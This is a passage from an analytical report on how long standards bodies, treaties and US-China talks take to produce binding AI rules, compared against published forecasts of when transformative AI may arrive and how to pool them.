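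In Europe these documents also lack legal force. For example, JTC 21's technical report on how its AI standards fit together will not lead to a presumption of conformity, according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. If standards are late, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, warns that extending their use before the EU has reformed its standards system could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) explains that the Commission proposed that reform in 2026, partly because the current system, which dates from 2012, has adapted poorly to software. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, so it will come too late to help the first AI standards.

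Another shortcut lets an outside organisation submit a finished text straight to the enquiry stage. In December 2006 the industry body Ecma did this with Microsoft's Office file formats, a document of about 6,000 pages. IBM and others backed a competing format that ISO had already published. In September 2007 only 53 per cent of participating members voted in favour, and 26 per cent of all votes were against, so the text failed both approval tests. Delegates then had five days to deal with about a thousand proposed changes, and enough countries changed their votes for the text to pass. ISO published the standard in November 2008, after dismissing appeals from four national bodies, so the shortcut saved little time. The dispute also damaged the committee's ordinary work, because several countries had joined just before the first vote and then ignored other business, and unrelated ballots failed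 for lack of participation.

### Publication and adoption

NIST published the AES cipher in 2001 but let federal agencies keep encrypting with a strengthened form of its predecessor until the end of 2023. The IETF published IPv6, a replacement for the internet's addressing system, in 1995. Thirty years later only about half of Google's users connected over IPv6, because a network that switches gains little until others do too.

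Adoption can also start early when a few companies control the software. Google's Chrome browser began using post-quantum encryption by default in April 2024, four months before NIST published the final standard. By late 2025, more than half of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare used it. Replacing the digital signatures that prove a website's identity is going much more slowly because it also involves certificate issuers and equipment that owners rarely update.

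The AI standards are at an earlier stage. Several developers, including Anthropic, hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, which show that a company has procedures for managing AI but not how safe its models are. Liu notes that the standard does not show the public where companies deploy AI, and that NIST's framework is not enforced. Legislatures can later give companies a reason to follow such guidance. A Texas law in effect since January 2026, for example, gives companies a legal defence if they substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI. Companies in Europe can already use EN 18286 to prepare for the AI Act, but the duty it covers does not bind anyone yet.

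## How long do treaties take?

Governments usually negotiate a treaty in two or three years, but getting from the first suggestion to a treaty in force typically takes about ten. Before they negotiate, states have to recognise the problem and spend years preparing definitions and ways to check compliance. After they adopt a text, enough of them have to ratify it, usually with their parliaments' approval, before it binds anyone. Inspectors may start work years after that.

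The table dates these phases for four treaties. The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which would ban all nuclear explosions, is still not in force.

| Phase | Montreal Protocol | NPT | CWC | CTBT |
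|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Scientists' warning, June 1974 | Irish proposal at the UN, October 1958 | UN resolution, December 1966 | Indian appeal, April 1954 |
| Preparation | UN action plan, March 1977 | UN resolution, December 1961 | Geneva disarmament talks, 1968 | Expert group on detecting tests, 1976 |
| Negotiation | December 1986 | 1965 | 1984 | January 1994 |
| Adoption | September 1987 | June 1968 | September 1992 | September 1996 |
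| Entry into force | January 1989 | March 1970 | April 1997 | Not yet |
| Working verification | Procedure for breaches, 1990 | First inspection agreement, February 1972 | First inspections, June 1997 | Provisional monitoring since about 2000 |
| Years from first official act to force | 11.8 | 11.4 | 30.4 | 72.7 so far |

The ozone count starts in 1977 because the warning of 1974 was a scientific paper and not an official act.

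### From first warning to first inspection

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone. Governments began talks in 1982 and adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, but it only committed them to cooperate on research and did not limit CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. Formal talks on limits opened in December 1986 and took nine months.

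The negotiators acted before there was proof that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone loss. They could move quickly because the Vienna Convention already provided a legal framework and DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1986 that it would accept limits. Their first agreement only required countries to halve CFC use, but it let the parties tighten the limits later by a vote, without another round of ratification. By 1990 they had agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000.

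The NPT took longer to negotiate because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over whether West Germany could share control of NATO's nuclear weapons. They proposed rival drafts in 1965 and did not agree on a common one until August 1967, with the article on inspections still blank. The treaty took effect in March 1970 with no inspection agreements in place. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, first had to write a model agreement and then conclude an agreement with each state. The first, with Finland, came in February 1972. The agreement covering West Germany, Italy and several neighbours took effect in February 1977, more than eight years after the treaty opened for signature.

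Inspection was also the main obstacle to a ban on chemical weapons. States had outlawed the use of poison gas in war in 1925 but not its possession. In 1972 they agreed to ban biological weapons without inspections, but they wanted inspections for chemical weapons. The Soviet Union resisted intrusive ones until 1987. Iraq's gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 made the ban more urgent, and the end of the Cold War made agreement easier. This time a preparatory commission spent four years writing procedures and training inspectors before the treaty took effect, so inspections began within two months of that date.

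The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) shows how a rule about entry into force can block a finished treaty. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing in April 1954. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty 42 years later, in 1996, after India had blocked it in the Geneva conference that negotiated it. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have all ratified it. Of these, the US Senate rejected it in 1999, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. A global network of sensors to detect explosions works anyway, under a preparatory commission that has operated since 1996.

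### Preparing for an opening

Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, compared ten arms control treaties and interviewed 21 diplomats, negotiators and other experts for the Secure World Foundation, an American space security group. He found that officials and experts had worked on most of the treaties for years, sometimes decades, before formal negotiations became politically possible. When a disaster or better relations between rivals made talks possible, negotiators already had definitions and inspection methods to draw on.

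The table uses the dates in Bennett's annex, except that it dates the first suggestion of the partial test ban to Nehru's appeal in 1954. The annex gives 1963, the year states signed the treaty. Some other starting dates are approximate, because the annex gives only a period such as "early 2000s".

| Treaty | First suggested | Years of formal negotiation | In force | Years from suggestion to force |
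|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START (US and Russian nuclear weapons) | about 2005 | 1 | 2011 | 6 |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1992 | 1 | 1999 | 7 |
| Cluster munitions | about 2001 | 1 | 2010 | 9 |
| Partial nuclear test ban | 1954 | 1 | 1963 | 9 |
| Outer space | 1957 | 2 | 1967 | 10 |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | 1958 | 3 | 1970 | 12 |
| Biological weapons | about 1959 | 3 | 1975 | 16 |
| Arms trade | about 1997 | 3 | 2014 | 17 |
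| Chemical weapons | 1966 | 8 | 1997 | 31 |
| Comprehensive nuclear test ban | 1954 | 3 | not yet | 72 so far |

The median treaty negotiation lasted about two and a half years, and the median time from first suggestion to entry into force was ten years. The median for legislatures was 6.4 years, but the two figures are not quite comparable because a first suggestion often comes before the first official act.

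Ten years is probably too short an estimate for treaties in general, because Bennett's sample favours successful ones. He chose ten of the 35 arms control treaties he had identified, partly for their many ratifications, good compliance and effect in reducing harm. The sample also excludes proposals that never became treaties. One such proposal is the treaty to stop the production of nuclear material for weapons, which the UN General Assembly called for in 1993. Negotiators still have not produced a text 33 years later. According to Bennett, India and Pakistan each thought the treaty would favour the other. Preparation cannot create the political conditions for a treaty, though it helps negotiators act when those conditions exist.

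Most of the successful treaties followed a disaster or an immediate threat, and most restricted weapons that armies did not much need. A 1995 protocol was an exception to the first pattern because it banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in war, but those weapons were also of doubtful military value. Bennett also found that negotiators agree more easily on limits to behaviour than on limits to numbers, and more easily without inspections. The CWC did not fit most of these patterns, and his interviewees called its existence close to a miracle. They credited the timing, since several powerful countries wanted it in the early 1990s, when relations between the former rivals were unusually good.

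Bennett expects AI to be especially hard to regulate by treaty. He relies on research by the political scientist Jane Vaynman and a co-author, who found that states struggle to control technologies whose civilian and military uses are closely mixed. Inspectors must check more places to detect cheating, and each visit reveals more about a country's industry and armed forces. A data centre that trains a model for drug research could also train one for cyberattacks. States did ban biological weapons, which pose the same difficulty, but only by leaving inspections out of the treaty.

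His interviewees were mostly Western, and many had spent their careers on arms control, so they had reasons to value long preparation. But the treaty dates support their view, because preparation took longer than negotiation in nearly every case.

### From signature to force

Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns on intellectual property, listed when 50 treaties were adopted and when they took effect. The treaties on intellectual property took a mean of 4.1 years to go from adoption to taking effect, and a median of 3.6. The others, which cover subjects from climate change to children's rights, took a mean of 3.4 years and a median of 1.9.

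KEI calculated these averages correctly, but its table has the landmine treaty entering into force in 2009 instead of 1999. With the right date, the mean for the other treaties falls to 2.9 years and the median to 1.8. The nine arms control treaties in force on Bennett's list took a median of 1.7 years. A little under two years is therefore a reasonable estimate for a treaty that does enter into force.

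KEI's averages leave out four treaties that were not yet in force when it made the table, some time after June 2012. Two have since taken effect, a convention on which courts should hear international business disputes after ten years and a treaty on performers' rights after nearly eight. Adding the courts convention to the corrected figures raises the mean to 3.3 years and leaves the median at 1.8.

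A high number of required ratifications does not explain the slow cases. The UN climate convention needed 50 ratifications and took less than two years to enter into force, while the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties needed 35 and took almost eleven.

Many states sign a treaty and never ratify it. In *Signed but Not Sealed* (2026), Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues looked for reasons in a database of 128 arms control agreements at Uppsala University. They compared agreements by the number of verification methods, whether they had procedures for disputes, and whether they had two parties or many. None of these made a statistically significant difference to how many states signed without ratifying. Agreements with more verification even had slightly fewer such states, though the relationship was weak.

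Their result does not contradict Bennett's finding that inspections make a text harder to agree, because states that object to inspections may prevent a treaty or refuse to sign it, and so never appear among the signatories. The analysis also came out of a two-day research event, and a count of verification methods is a crude measure of how intrusive they are. Its figures needed correcting too, since the main text reports that 33 states have signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it, while the end note gives 25 of 143 signatories from current UN records.

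Andersson Sundén and colleagues think domestic politics is the more likely cause, based on earlier research and individual cases. American presidents, for example, need two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) records that START I, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons signed in 1991, took effect only in late 1994, and START II, signed in 1993, never did. Long delays also put treaties at risk, because a new government may not want what the last one signed.

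### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

Governments have had a chance to start early on one military use of AI, weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. A UN human rights expert called for a pause on them in 2013. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons first met on the subject in May 2014 and set up a formal expert group in 2016. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross urged states to finish negotiating a binding treaty by 2026, as NE Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* reported.

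The natural place to begin that negotiation was the convention's review conference in November 2026, which takes place only once every five years (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed talks on a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). But all 128 parties have to agree. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules (Farge, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, 2026).

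*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates weakened the proposal over the last two days. On Thursday evening, they were still disputing whether to "negotiate" a protocol or merely "consider and formulate" an instrument. On Friday, the majority gave up the word "protocol". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" "prohibitions and restrictions" under the draft, and Russia objected to both terms. By half past three, states would only have to "elaborate" an instrument. Løvold works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but Farge also reported that delegates argued for hours overnight over a few words.

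The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant step, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said people could see the glass as half full or half empty. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the physicist Max Tegmark complained that states had merely agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year". If states adopt a binding protocol at the end of 2028 and ratify it in the usual time, just under two years, it will take effect in late 2030, more than sixteen years after their first meeting.

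Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention with whoever is willing, as states did on landmines. After the same convention failed to ban mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty. They finished it in less than a year, and it took effect in March 1999. The group that banned cluster munitions later copied much of its procedural wording. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which fear a Russian attack, gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could also come quickly, but it would not bind the states most likely to build them.

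### Talks on AI in general

International summits on AI have produced declarations but no binding rules. Governments agreed on statements about the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. That agreement broke down at the Paris summit in February 2025, when the United States and Britain did not sign the final statement. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a leaked draft of that statement contained no firm commitments, and US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety.

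The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, produced the first binding treaty on AI. It set up a committee on AI in September 2019 and adopted the text four years and eight months later, in May 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign it that September. The treaty needs only five ratifications, three of them from Council members, but it was still not in force at the end of 2025. It requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. It excludes national defence and lets each government choose how to apply the principles to private companies, so even in force it would do little to limit the training of very powerful systems.

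Such a limit would need the United States and China to take part. Their officials held a first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

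Their presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. After two and a half years, the two countries have channels for negotiation but are not negotiating a treaty text. Researchers have drafted possible terms. For example, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes strict oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

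### Estimating the time to a US-China agreement

In *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, Guest (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, tried to estimate how long a US-China agreement on training the most powerful models would take. He counted from what he called a "risk awareness moment", after which officials or the public worry so much about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not certain. He averaged the times for five groups of past agreements, giving more weight to those he thought most similar.

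| Group of past agreements | Weight | Mean years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on each main category of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer states | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

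The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest lowered it to about four, with a 90 per cent interval of two to eight years, mainly because he expected frightened leaders to hurry. He also thought it 70 per cent likely that, within six months of signature, the agreement would be in force or states would mostly be following it informally.

The weighted average of 4.5 years depends heavily on the third group, which contributes 1.9 years. Without that group, the average falls to 3.3 years. The inspection agreements in the third group followed a standard model under a treaty that the states had already joined, and their times run until each agreement took effect, not until signature. Most of the figures, however, understate the total time, because they start with formal negotiations or a first written proposal and leave out the long preparation that Bennett describes. Guest acknowledged this gap, and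 also that some agreements appear in more than one group, which makes the range of outcomes look narrower than it is.

All five groups also include only completed agreements. Guest found no data on how often proposed agreements succeed, so he estimated that separately. He put the chance of serious negotiations at about 40 per cent if officials and the public in the United States and China were alarmed and campaigners pushed hard for an agreement. He multiplied a 60 per cent chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what they wanted by a 70 per cent chance that talks with China would then begin.

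Some past alarms led to agreements in much less than four years, and others took much longer. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the partial test ban ten months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, though they had already been discussing a test ban for years. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the report of Antarctic ozone loss. Nuclear weapons took longer to control. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused, and the talks collapsed within a few years. The partial test ban, signed eighteen years after Hiroshima, was the first treaty to restrict the superpowers' own testing programmes. Few people in 1946 doubted the danger, but the two governments did not trust each other enough to accept the controls.

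In a 2023 follow-up, another researcher estimated at least a 40 per cent chance that there would be enough time to reach an agreement before transformative AI arrives. The researcher put the chance of a risk awareness moment among American and Chinese officials by 2026 at about 60 per cent, used Guest's figure of four years, and relied on a review of forecasts whose median date for transformative AI was 2045. These inputs roughly support the estimate. On those forecasts, the chance that transformative AI arrives after mid-2031 is a little under 80 per cent, and multiplying by 60 per cent gives about 47 per cent. But the 60 per cent was a guess, and the researcher left out public opinion, which Guest thought would probably matter too.

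By December 2026 the two presidents were discussing AI in person, which fits the forecast of growing alarm. But the published accounts of their meeting mention no limit on training runs, and Trump has dismissed calls for mandatory rules at home. Under Guest's definition, the four years start only when such extreme measures are politically possible, and it is doubtful that they are.

If negotiations started now, the agreement would come at the end of 2030. On Toby Ord's forecast, there is about a 15 per cent chance that AI able to take over the world arrives first, rising to about a third if the negotiations take eight years. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches the best human experts is 2030, so on his forecast the agreement has about an even chance of being in time. Guest gives serious negotiations a 40 per cent chance, which reduces the chance of a timely agreement to roughly one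 in three on Ord's forecast and one in five on Kokotajlo's.

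## When do forecasters expect transformative AI, and why do they disagree?

Forecasts of transformative AI and similar milestones now range from 2027 into the next century. The earliest come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than the top human experts at virtually every task would exist before 2028. Earlier that year, Kokotajlo had put only about a 10 per cent chance on that happening by 2027.

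AI researchers give the latest dates. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of them in 2023. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Median | Spread |
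|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers | 2027 | |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | About the end of 2027 | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Earlier in 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all tasks | 2030 | 80% interval, 2027 to after 2050 |
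| Metaculus, a forecasting site | 2025 | AGI, by the site's own criteria | About 2030 | Wide, with a long late tail |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | |
| Toby Ord | 2026 | AI that could take over the world and doubles the rate of progress | 2038 | 80% interval, 3 to 100 years |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
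| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |

Kokotajlo and Ord published enough points on their curves to give a probability for particular years. The figures below are linear interpolations between those points, so they are approximate.

| By the end of | Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026 | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 28% | 7% |
| 2030 | 50% | 15% |
| 2035 | 73% | 37% |
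| 2040 | 80% | Just over 50% |

Kokotajlo's column is already out of date, since he signed the November forecast. Ord's also dates from before the evidence that changed Kokotajlo's mind.

### Which event they are forecasting

Forecasters disagree partly about which event to date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things people mean by a timeline, including the first AI with a given ability, its first effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These could be years apart. RAND's reviewers similarly distinguish between capability, deployment and the transformation of society.

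The wording of a question can affect forecasts as much as its subject. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap between the survey's medians for tasks and occupations to economic deployment, which full automation would require in addition to ability. But Grace's questionnaire told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job, so the two dates should be close. Different respondents answered the two questions, and asking about occupations instead of tasks apparently added decades. Even under a single definition, changes in wording moved the answers by ten to fifteen years. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' expectations moved earlier by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations. The survey is better evidence of that shift than of any particular date.

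Forecasters would still disagree even if they agreed on definitions. RAND's reviewers found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The reviewers name three underlying disputes: whether current methods can reach general ability at all, how quickly capability then grows, and how quickly its effects spread.

### Whether AI speeds up AI research

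If AI does a large part of the work of building better AI, progress can accelerate, and forecasts that extend past trends give dates that are too late. Until recently, outsiders had little besides company statements to judge whether this was happening. The most detailed outside study so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment from the company.

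METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

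METR's staff also guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Readers can't check the most important part, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the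 company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a doubling is larger than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Capability grows through more computing power for training and through better methods. If training compute supplied between a third and a half of the old growth, and its own growth has not sped up, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for the total growth rate to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate.

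Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speedup. She raises the figure to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. In an informal poll, Anthropic employees said AI made them about 12 times as fast.

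This evidence changed the AI Futures Project's views. Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then used several methods to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give it up.

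| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
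| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's figure | February 2027 |

The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use data from a single company or METR's estimate of that company's speed. An error there would shift nearly all of them together. The full model is also sensitive to small additions. When the group required it to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May as well, the date moved later.

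Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then changed his mind about their implications. One of his objections is that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not experiment compute, and a company whose researchers had become more productive would naturally give them more computing power for experiments. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute from its trend level would make progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

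He also thinks the employees' reports are far too high. He calculates that if AI made each researcher even 7 times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its headcount, to keep using the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. GPT-5.2 is a fair baseline because METR was also measuring the change since late 2025, but OpenAI's researchers may gain less from AI than Anthropic's do.

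Tadepalli's case against the 80 per cent is good, but the case against the doubling is weaker, because Anthropic's models are improving faster whichever input is responsible. The cause still affects what happens next, since a speed-up from buying more chips lasts only while the spending grows, whereas one from AI could compound. Mowshowitz thinks the new evidence should shorten timelines, but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under half.

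### How fast its effects spread

An AI that excels at AI research would not necessarily be able to run a hospital or a building site. Tadepalli notes that people with long timelines usually doubt that the first ability would soon lead to the second. They expect progress to depend on data from other fields, which takes time to collect. METR's work at Anthropic provides no evidence for or against this. Mowshowitz disagrees with them and thinks a superhuman AI researcher would quickly build its successors.

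The economic record so far gives some support to each side. AI use has spread faster than expected, though from a low base. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that people were using AI for 5.7 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, well ahead of forecasts. But Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and nothing on the scale of an industrial revolution has appeared.

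### How much weight trends deserve, and who has been right

AI has improved fairly steadily on many measures, and forecasters disagree about how far to extend those trends. One such measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* reported that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, up from threefold before 2024, but expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) pointed out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to a fully automated programmer, or whether any finite one would.

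Checking past forecasts helps test how much to trust the trends. Todd, who writes about AI careers and forecasting, scored predictions made over the previous 18 months, including his own. Some of his came from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that puts the same questions to experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting geopolitical events.

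| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes with 80% reliability (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
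| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd had given only a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of 2027. Progress sped up in 2024 and stayed on the faster trend. Todd says he underestimated it partly because he didn't know whether that trend would last, so he forecast something halfway between it and the earlier one.

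Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and not by much. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Todd corrects for company leaders' optimism by assuming that things they expect in six months will take six to eighteen.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known short-timeline scenario, also ran ahead of events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) acknowledged that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 went at roughly 65 per cent of the speed the scenario imagined, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. But the scenario had the leading company earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. METR's estimate of the speed-up due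 to AI itself would also put the real world five months ahead of the scenario on that measure.

Short-range forecasts have done better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasters surveyed about 2025 expected a FrontierMath score of 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. Their one large miss was a cybersecurity test, on which their forecast was 20 points too low. Forecasters have been roughly right a year ahead but have expected much slower progress than occurred over longer periods, as we would expect if they underestimate how fast growth compounds.

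This record is some evidence in favour of the forecasters who took the trends seriously, but it can't settle when transformative AI will arrive. It covers only eighteen months, and the questions with clear answers are mostly about benchmarks, where AI is strongest. Nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of AGI itself. The same forecasters also have a worse record outside technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed a well-known set of predictions Kokotajlo made before ChatGPT and found that most of the technical ones held up, but most of those about politics and culture did not. Because politics and business determine how fast AI capabilities spread, that weakness affects forecasts of transformation more than forecasts of capability.

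### How to combine forecasts

An institution that can't tell which forecaster is right can combine them. The sound way is to average their probabilities for the same event by the same date:

F(*t*) = *w*₁F₁(*t*) + *w*₂F₂(*t*)

Here F₁(*t*) is the first forecaster's probability that the event has happened by year *t*, and the weights *w* add up to one. The result is the pooled forecast. Averaging the forecasters' median dates instead can be badly misleading. In a hypothetical example, the first forecaster is fairly sure AI will arrive very soon, while the second expects it around the middle of the century.

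| By the end of | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Pooled, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 2029 | 50% | 1% | 25.5% |
| 2033 | 90% | 3% | 46.5% |
| 2035 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 2038 | 98% | 10% | 54% |
| 2047 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2055 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 2060 | 100% | 90% | 95% |

Their medians are 2029 and 2047, which average to 2038, but neither forecaster thinks 2038 is a likely year. In the pooled forecast, the event has only a 7.5 per cent chance of happening from 2034 to 2038, and a 46.5 per cent chance of happening before 2034. Averaging dates also doesn't work if a forecaster thinks the event may never happen, because "never" has no date.

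The pooled curve is wide because it covers both forecasts. Its 80 per cent interval spans 27 years, from 2028 to 2055, compared with 6 years for the first forecaster and 22 for the second. The variance of an equally weighted pool is the average of the two forecasters' variances plus the square of half the distance between their mean dates. The last term reflects only their disagreement, so it remains even if each forecaster is certain.

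Pooling also gives the chance that AI arrives before an institution has responded, which is the average of the chances each forecaster implies. An averaged date doesn't provide this. But the forecasts have to be about the same event. Pooling Erdil's date for remote work with Ord's for AI that could take over the world would mix disagreement about when AI will arrive with differences in what is being forecast.

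### Ord's case for broad timelines, and the objection to it

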